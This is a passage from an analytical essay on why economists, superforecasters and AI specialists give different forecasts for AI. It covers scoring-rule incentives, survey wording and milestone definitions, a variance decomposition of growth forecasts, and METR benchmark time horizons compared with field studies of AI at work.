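p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and reports 20% expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 5% raises the expected score to 0.1825, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

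The penalty for misreporting a small probability is tiny, however. A superforecaster who believed in 2022 that AGI had a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, but reported 1%, would expect to lose (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 points, which worsens the average over 200 questions by 0.000008. Even if AGI did arrive by 2030, the average would be only about 0.0004 worse than if they had reported 5%. They could easily care more about avoiding slight embarrassment in front of other superforecasters than about a difference that small.

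Questions about 2050 do even less for a reputation built on short-range geopolitics, since nobody can score them for decades.

Superforecasters therefore had little to gain from getting a long-range forecast right, but this doesn't explain why they would err towards late dates. Competition for the title could even have encouraged bolder forecasts. Most superforecasters qualified by their rank, and when only rank matters, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest forecasts, because exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of finishing at the top.

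By 2026, superforecasters were willing to predict that AI would beat them at forecasting. LEAP asked when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of AI's forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to calling this "bullish", because many superforecasters also wrote that an early win would mean little. For example, the human baseline dates from 2024, and AI developers get many attempts to beat it. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the quotations it provides support its objection. Still, forecasters who were mainly protecting their status would have had good reason to give a later date.

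### Named votes and confidential answers

If fear for their reputations makes economists cautious, they should be more cautious in named surveys than in confidential ones. The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe and publishes their votes and comments by name. The table gives the American panel's answers to three of these polls, *AI and Productivity Growth* (about 2023), *AI and Growth* (late 2025), and *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026).

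| Statement about AI | Poll | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its use over ten years will substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades | 2023 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| It will substantially raise growth in income per person within ten years | Late 2025 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| It will substantially raise unemployment within ten years | May 2026 | 9% | 66% | 25% |
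| It will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers within ten years | May 2026 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The 2023 row counts the 38 votes equally, while the others weight them by each economist's confidence.

Karger and colleagues published their economists' forecasts by group and quoted their reasons anonymously. The economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was an ordinary 2.5%. In the named poll of late 2025, nearly half the votes were for a substantial increase and 8% were against. The named economists look bolder, if anything, whereas the reputation explanation implies that they would be more cautious.

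This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the questions are so different. In the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, "substantial" means big enough to make "a difference that matters". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with the statement in late 2025, gave a better than even chance that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The median forecast in the confidential survey is 0.8 points above the usual official and private long-run forecasts. The typical economist in that survey might therefore have agreed with the Clark Center's statement too.

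"Uncertain" can also cover very different beliefs. Richard Thaler chose it in 2023 and commented, "Seems unlikely but who knows?" Caroline Hoxby chose it with a confidence of 10, writing that she was confident the matter was uncertain. An economist who privately gives explosive growth a 10% chance can vote "uncertain" without attracting attention. Karger and colleagues asked for numbers, which makes such a belief harder to keep private. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a one in ten chance of growth of 7% or more in the late 2040s.

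The panels also contain different people. Karger and colleagues invited the Clark Center's American panellists, but hardly any well-known economists took part. Eminent professors with secure jobs probably risk little by being bold, as Lamont's results suggest, so the Clark Center panellists' eminence could hide any effect of publishing their names.

The job questions are also hard to compare. In comments on the Clark Center's May 2026 poll, Erik Hurst wrote that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labour force participation instead of raising unemployment. James Stock also thought a fall in participation was more likely. The economists who answered confidentially forecast that participation would fall, which is compatible with the named economists' answers even though few of the named economists expected higher unemployment.

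No published study seems to have asked the same economists about AI both with and without their names attached, so there is little direct evidence for the reputation explanation. Even that comparison could mislead because, according to Marinovic and colleagues, people in the industry say forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same figures they have prepared for publication.

The payments in the 2026 study gave participants little reason to skew their answers in either direction. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, and offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations, ten for experts and two for superforecasters. None of the payments they describe depended on accuracy, so an economist lost no money by entering a bold number and earned nothing extra for working out an accurate one.

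Some economists were uneasy about forecasting very high growth even when their answers were confidential. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* quotes one who entered 20% growth as the best case for 2050 but called such figures "somewhat meaningless". Readers could not identify this economist, so fear of public ridicule is probably not the reason for the unease. Economists may have absorbed their profession's caution so fully that they apply it even in private. If so, comparing named with confidential answers would not reveal its effect, because it would influence both.

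### The case for caution and the incentives at AI companies

Professional caution may make forecasts better. In Lamont's data, radical forecasts were generally less accurate. Colleagues who insist on evidence from past data will reject many bad predictions of a new economic era, along with the rare good one.

Caution that comes from copying other forecasters is harder to defend. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' attempts to stand out make the average forecast 30–100% more precise, because individual exaggerations cancel out and more private information gets into the average. Herding should make the average less precise. Each economist's forecast would look sensible, but the average would leave out the evidence each of them had withheld.

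People at AI companies have incentives to make bold forecasts, because their employers need to attract investors and staff, and many employees own shares. Financial analysts are the closest well-studied parallel. Marinovic and colleagues cite research finding that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after accounting for accuracy. AI companies' public statements are also far bolder than AI specialists' confidential survey answers, as one would expect if these incentives matter. But the statements come from chief executives, and very few company staff answered the survey.

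Commercial incentives can't explain most of the gap in 2022. The other experts in that year's tournament had no commercial stake in AI, yet the full expert group was about as confident of AGI by 2050 as the AI specialists were.

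## Different definitions of the milestone

Surveys about the future of AI don't all ask about the same event. Two groups can give dates that are decades apart simply because they answered questions about different milestones. These are the main ones, with a forecast for each:

| Milestone | Includes physical work? | Requires adoption? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Up to him | Up to him | Superforecasters, 2022: 20.5% by 2050 |
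| AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, for up to five times the cost | No | No | Superforecasters, 2026: about 40% by 2047 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | No | AI researchers, 2023: 50% by 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes | No | AI researchers, 2023: 50% by 2116 |
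| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | In practice | Yes | Superforecasters, 2022: 3.8% by 2070 |
| Growth reaches about 30% a year | In practice | Yes | No group's median came close in 2026 |

Seemingly minor details in a definition can decide whether AI has reached a milestone. An AI that did the work of a $50-an-hour accountant for $200 an hour could count towards AGI in LEAP's survey but not in the AI researchers' surveys, which require machines to be cheaper than people. If AI mastered office work while robots still struggled to wire a house, AI could have reached LEAP's milestone and still be far from automating every occupation.

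The Forecasting Research Institute described the same milestone in two ways. Its LEAP question set the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in its announcement of the results describes AI that beats "top human performance", which is a higher threshold.

### All tasks or all occupations

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from AI researchers themselves. In autumn 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked different groups of researchers two very similar questions. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another the same about every occupation. They told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption".

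| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the expected wait between three and a half and four times as long. This is inconsistent, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations within 122 years. In all three surveys in the series, the date for occupations has been more than sixty years after the date for tasks.

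Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Those who got the occupation questions first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. The researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have forgotten the instruction to ignore adoption.

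The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half the researchers estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached by given years, and the other half estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. By comparison, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else.

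Question format affects the comparison of superforecasters in 2022 and 2026. The XPT asked for probabilities by fixed years, which tends to produce later dates, while LEAP asked for the year the milestone would be reached. This difference could explain some of the superforecasters' apparent change of mind, but probably not most of it, because the specialists' forecasts barely moved between the same two surveys.

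Economists usually think about jobs and AI researchers about tasks, so an economist and a researcher with identical beliefs might give very different dates for advanced AI. This explanation is plausible, but no published survey seems to have asked economists about both jobs and tasks.

### Cunningham's claim

Differing definitions also make growth forecasts hard to compare. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in a model by Epoch AI. AI Frontiers puts the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

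Tom Cunningham, an economist, thinks the forecasters disagree mostly because they expect different AI. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters disagree much less about AI's current effects, how fast it will spread or how well it can replace human services.

The assumptions behind the estimates give him some support. Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that using it will be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, so it affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that it saves 27% of labour costs on each affected task. Because labour is only part of total costs, productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assume that machines take over all work within 20 years, and estimate growth of 18% a year.

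Whether automation is profitable is partly an economic question. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own estimates from the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his. Growth reaches 12% a year in Epoch AI's model when AI has automated 40% of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even free and unlimited cognitive work raises output by only a fifth to a half in total. A growth rate and a one-off gain aren't directly comparable, but these two models clearly differ in their assumptions about the economy as well as about AI.

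A model's output may differ from its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch AI's model, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Published estimates can't settle the question, because each author chooses which AI to assume. A better test is to have everyone assume the same AI and see how much they still disagree. Karger and colleagues tried to do this with their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

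### Four sources of variance

Their method divides the total spread of the forecasts into four parts. In an invented example with two forecasters, Ann gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Ann expects growth of 6% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, while Ben expects 2% either way. Each of these growth forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

The spread is measured as variance, the square of the standard deviation. It has four sources:

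- **Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario.** This contributes 1.4² = 1.96.
- **Disagreement about growth within a scenario.** Ann and Ben disagree only about rapid progress. Ann's forecast for that scenario gets three times the weight of Ben's, because she thinks it three times as likely, so the average is 5%. The variance around it is 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3. Rapid progress has an average probability of 20%, so this contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.60.
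- **Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.** Average growth is 3 points higher with rapid progress than without it. For a forecaster who gives rapid progress probability p, the variance is 3² × p(1 − p). That is 1.89 for Ann and 0.81 for Ben, or 1.35 on average.
- **Disagreement about which scenario will happen.** Each forecaster's probability is 10 points from the average of 20%, which contributes 3² × 0.1² = 0.09.

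The total is 4.00. The table compares the example with the result for economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030:

| Source of variance | Ann and Ben | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 49% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 15% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 34% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 2% | 0.3% |

For the economists, the first two rows add up to 94.9% and the last two to 5.1%. Most of the 94.9% is each economist's own uncertainty about what growth would be, rather than disagreement between economists. The figures relevant to Cunningham's claim are 16.1% for disagreement about AI's effects and 0.3% for disagreement about AI progress. By that measure, disagreement about AI's effects was about 50 times as important. The corresponding figures were 19.4% and 0.3% for growth in the late 2040s, and 39.7% and 0.2% for labour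 force participation in 2050.

Economists disagreed about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts. Their median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid would raise expected growth by only about 0.1 points. Assuming rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

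### What the calculation could miss

Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% when pooling them, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. Some experts had forecast growth well above that. The cap is sensible for describing typical economists, but it hides much of the disagreement about explosive growth. For example, the variance between forecasts of 3% and 30% is 182, but capping the second at 10% reduces it to 12.

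Another problem is that the researchers fitted a normal curve to only three points from each person's distribution, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They asked for all three only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, and worked out the forecasts for the other scenarios by subtraction, which sometimes gave an impossible result. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with median growth of 6%, can't also think there is only a 10% chance of growth above 3% overall. The researchers removed such answers, which made up between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question. Because a high probability of rapid progress makes such a contradiction more likely, this may have excluded some of the economists who thought rapid progress most likely.

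The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about the slow one, so it counts any disagreement over slow versus moderate progress as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the result much, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the spread of the economists' probabilities suggests that the misclassified part is less than 2% of the total variance.

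Respondents may also have interpreted the "rapid" scenario differently. It combines research, programming and creative work with robotics, and respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. One person might have imagined AI that barely met the description, while another imagined AI that far exceeded it. Karger and colleagues think these differences had a limited effect, because the written explanations departed from the scenario in a fairly consistent way.

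That defence is fair for forecasts up to 2030 but weaker for the late 2040s. The scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030, so respondents could imagine anything from a plateau to superintelligence over the following 15 years. Specialists who forecast growth of 10% may have assumed much better AI by 2045 than the economists did. Part of the long-run growth gap could therefore still reflect different expectations of AI progress, as Cunningham argued.

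The two analyses also cover different people. Cunningham compared published estimates, including the most extreme, while the variance figures here measure disagreement among economists. Economists could disagree with each other mainly about economics, while the most bullish people at AI companies disagree with all of them about AI.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP had used the same three scenarios in its first survey, in 2025. Its question drew two criticisms that also matter for comparing the groups.

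That survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The report on the survey treated the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why it mattered.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. LEAP scored answers by squared error, which makes the average the best answer:

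0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

If LEAP had scored answers by absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, since that is the share in the more likely case. Neither number matches the forecaster's 23%. Few people would work this out during a long survey whose scenario question alone took up three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

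The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel, saying that researchers can score such a forecast in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. Both points are reasonable, but also asking for forecasters' own beliefs, as titotal suggested, would have taken little extra effort. Respondents to the 2026 economic study did give probabilities, though still about which scenario a panel of experts would choose.

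Bouchard's other criticism was that even the "slow" scenario described very capable AI. In it, AI does a good deal of freelance programming, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

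The software half of this objection is now weaker, because by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability. The objection is stronger for robots, and it identifies a real flaw in the scale. Someone who expected AI to stall completely had to choose "slow", as did someone who expected it to automate half of a day's freelance programming. If superforecasters, who gave "slow" the highest probability, included more people expecting a stall, the scale would have made the groups look closer than they were. The institute agreed to make clear that respondents were only choosing the best match of three scenarios.

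### When everyone answers the same question

An economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% and an AI researcher who expects machines to be able to do every task by 2047 could both be right. Different wording can account for nearly all of the apparent conflict, because the economist is predicting output and the researcher is predicting what machines will be able to do.

The difference in definitions explains much less of the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists in 2022. The gap is at least 33 percentage points if the superforecasters' 13% for labour-replacing AI by 2070 is compared with the specialists' answer about Bostrom's verdict by 2050. It was still 25.5 points on the Bostrom question, which both groups answered. The two groups may have disagreed about what would convince him, but nobody seems to have asked them about that.

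By 2026, economists and specialists who were asked the same question disagreed little about AI up to 2030. If the economists kept their own median growth forecasts for each scenario but adopted the specialists' average probabilities, their expected growth up to 2030 would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points. The two groups disagreed much more about the late 2040s. When both were asked about growth under rapid AI progress, the median specialist's forecast was 1.8 percentage points higher than the median economist's. The question's wording can explain that gap only to the extent that the two groups imagined different AI after 2030.

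## Benchmark scores against evidence from real work

In March 2025 METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In July it reported that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use AI. Both studies were careful and covered AI models from early 2025. The first gave reason to expect powerful AI within years, though someone who trusted the second more might have expected a long wait.

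AI specialists tend to follow benchmark scores, while economists tend to wait for measurements of AI's effect on real work. This difference may explain some of the gap between their forecasts.

### The case for and against benchmarks

Every model gets the same questions on a benchmark, so anyone can compare a model from 2026 with one from 2023. Testers can often run the questions within days of a model's release, whereas a field study takes months or years. Scores have also climbed steadily enough for people to project the trend forward. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal."

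Economists have good reasons to discount the scores. Benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, mostly tasks that a computer can mark. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, contrasts these tasks with work that requires judgment, where AI does worse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies can train models by trial and error in those fields because answers are easy to check.

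A small benchmark can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of hard programming problems, far above the earlier leaders. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's report of this result pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them.

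Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, and nobody has to use the output afterward. In a 2025 METR study of 18 real programming tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. None of that code was good enough to use without further work, so an employer would have had to pay someone to find and fix the problems.

Economists also worry that models may have seen a test's questions and answers before, since they learn from much of the internet. This is a real problem for old tests, but it can't explain AI's results in mathematics in 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, which had no known answers to leak. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics, high test scores did turn out to predict research ability.

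### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so that the scale would still work after AI had mastered any particular test.

They first collected 170 tasks, from picking out a type of file (three seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours). They then paid professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Next they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

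chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. If a model's 50% horizon were two hours and its 80% horizon were five times shorter, it would have an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one.

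The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. When AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

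| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6. That range is wide because the model could do nearly every task in the set. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

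In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to Faisal, the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports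 that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

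The largest problem is that METR timed professionals who were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. A job that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

### Experiments with people at work

The best-known field study is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, first published in 2023. It covered 5,172 customer-support staff at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies, so the researchers could compare staff who had the assistant with staff who didn't. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled workers gained about 30%, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. The researchers think the assistant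 spread the habits of the best staff to everyone else.

METR's 2025 trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2% to 39%.

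The programmers' mistake is a reason for caution about surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings. The experts METR consulted were even less accurate. Economists predicted that AI would cut the programmers' time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. If economists generally distrusted AI's usefulness at work, they should have given a much lower figure.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to the results of a larger trial that began in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. But between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed many of the tasks where it helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but its trial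 could no longer measure by how much.

To avoid this problem, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone AI and varied the model. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task that had an unusually clear measure of success, and it did not test how people performed without AI. Still, the newer model was much more useful to people as well as better on tests.

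Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two were at the top of its index of benchmark results. That standard is high, and work that falls short of it can still save someone time, so this result doesn't contradict METR's pilot.

### Tests built from paid work

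Some tests draw on real jobs but still use fixed questions, as benchmarks do. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person on 48% of tasks. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

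The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, appeared a month after GDPval and seemed to show the opposite. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The best AI agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

The projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks, and many required visual work that AI was bad at. The pass mark also differed. An AI could do well on GDPval by writing a slightly better document than a professional, but a freelance client needs every file to open and every part to fit. The share of paid work that AI could do in autumn 2025 was therefore 48% or 2.5%, depending on the jobs tested and what counted as done.

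OpenAI's measurement of its own research is closer still to ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed the tasks the company's researchers gave them. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

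In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's data with METR's scale. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Benchmark results suggested that the same models could reach 80% success on tasks 33 times as long. He found an even larger difference using Google's data. He argues that forecasters should trust evidence from real work over extrapolated test scores.

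The comparison has weaknesses. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's tests of those models. Researchers also presumably choose harder tasks for agents as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower. But the gap would still matter if it were only tenfold.

### How both kinds of evidence can be right

Part of the gap comes from reliability. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on the benchmark. Suppose also that 15% of the tasks at a real company fail whatever their length, because the instructions are wrong or the agent can't get the data it needs. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model then has to succeed at 94% of the tasks that can be done. Its 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to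 24 minutes. OpenAI's figures are similar. Nearly half of three-hour tasks succeed, but the success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 12 minutes.

Checking takes time too. In another invented example, a programmer needs an hour for a task, or can spend five minutes explaining it to an AI and then check the result. If the AI has failed, the programmer still has to spend the full hour. The average times are:

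| AI's success rate | Checking takes 15 minutes | Checking takes 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 95% | 23 minutes | 43 minutes |

An AI that succeeds half the time makes this programmer 17% faster when checking its work is easy and 17% slower when checking is hard. Checking was probably hard in METR's 2025 trial, because the projects were large and the programmers had high standards.

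The workers and tasks in that trial also fit the benchmark's time scale poorly. The tasks took the programmers about two hours each, so newcomers would have needed 10 to 36 hours if they take 5 to 18 times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about one hour. A careful reader of METR's benchmark would not have expected the AI to do those tasks alone, though it might have helped with parts of them. Customer-support staff, by contrast, had many short conversations about similar problems, and even a much weaker AI made them more productive.

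Field studies also describe old models. The customer-support assistant used a version of GPT-3, and staff began using it about two years before ChatGPT came out. If horizons double every four months, a study published a year after its first test describes AI with an eighth of the current horizon.

People need time to change how they work, as factory owners did with electric motors. The programmers in the first METR trial mostly worked with an AI on one task at a time. By the second trial, some were running several agents at once. This may be a much better way to use AI, but it made the hours spent on each task hard to record, so any gain from working this way could have gone unmeasured.

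### A constant gap or a growing one

If AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks but improves equally fast on both, forecasters can account for the difference by adding a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, performance on real work would be about 18 months behind, which would hardly matter to a forecast for 2050. If the gap keeps growing, the delay could be much longer.

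In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but it improved on them about as quickly as on the tidier ones. But even the messier tasks were much tidier than most jobs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes it as unsettled whether human times on test tasks carry over to messy ones.

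Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. But four months at one company is a short record, and the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from March to October. METR's newest tests are a better reason to suspect that the gap will last for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

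Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that weak judgment hasn't prevented AI from speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But it had to withhold much of its evidence at Anthropic's request, and its main published measure of progress was an index of benchmark scores.

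### Which gave the earlier warning?

Benchmark trends were an earlier sign of what AI would be able to do. METR originally found that AI's time horizon doubled every seven months. Extending that trend from OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and had a 110-minute horizon, gives a 40-hour horizon in autumn 2027. AI reached about that level a year earlier, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. People who extended the trend expected enormous progress but still underestimated it.

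The 2025 trial provided no such warning. It was good evidence about experienced programmers using that spring's tools, but a reader who took the programmers' slowdown as a sign that AI was stalling would have been wrong within a year. A single field study measures the effect of one product at one time, so it can't show a trend. Repeating the trial with each new model would help, but that becomes hard once people refuse to work without AI, as METR found in its second attempt.

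Field evidence was more useful than benchmark scores for predicting what employers would gain. Output and employment in the wider economy had changed little by late 2026, although GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval might have suggested that AI was about to take over most office work. Economists who relied on workplace studies had the right kind of evidence for forecasting growth over the next few years, but not for judging when a machine would be able to do a task at all, because such studies can begin only once the AI exists.

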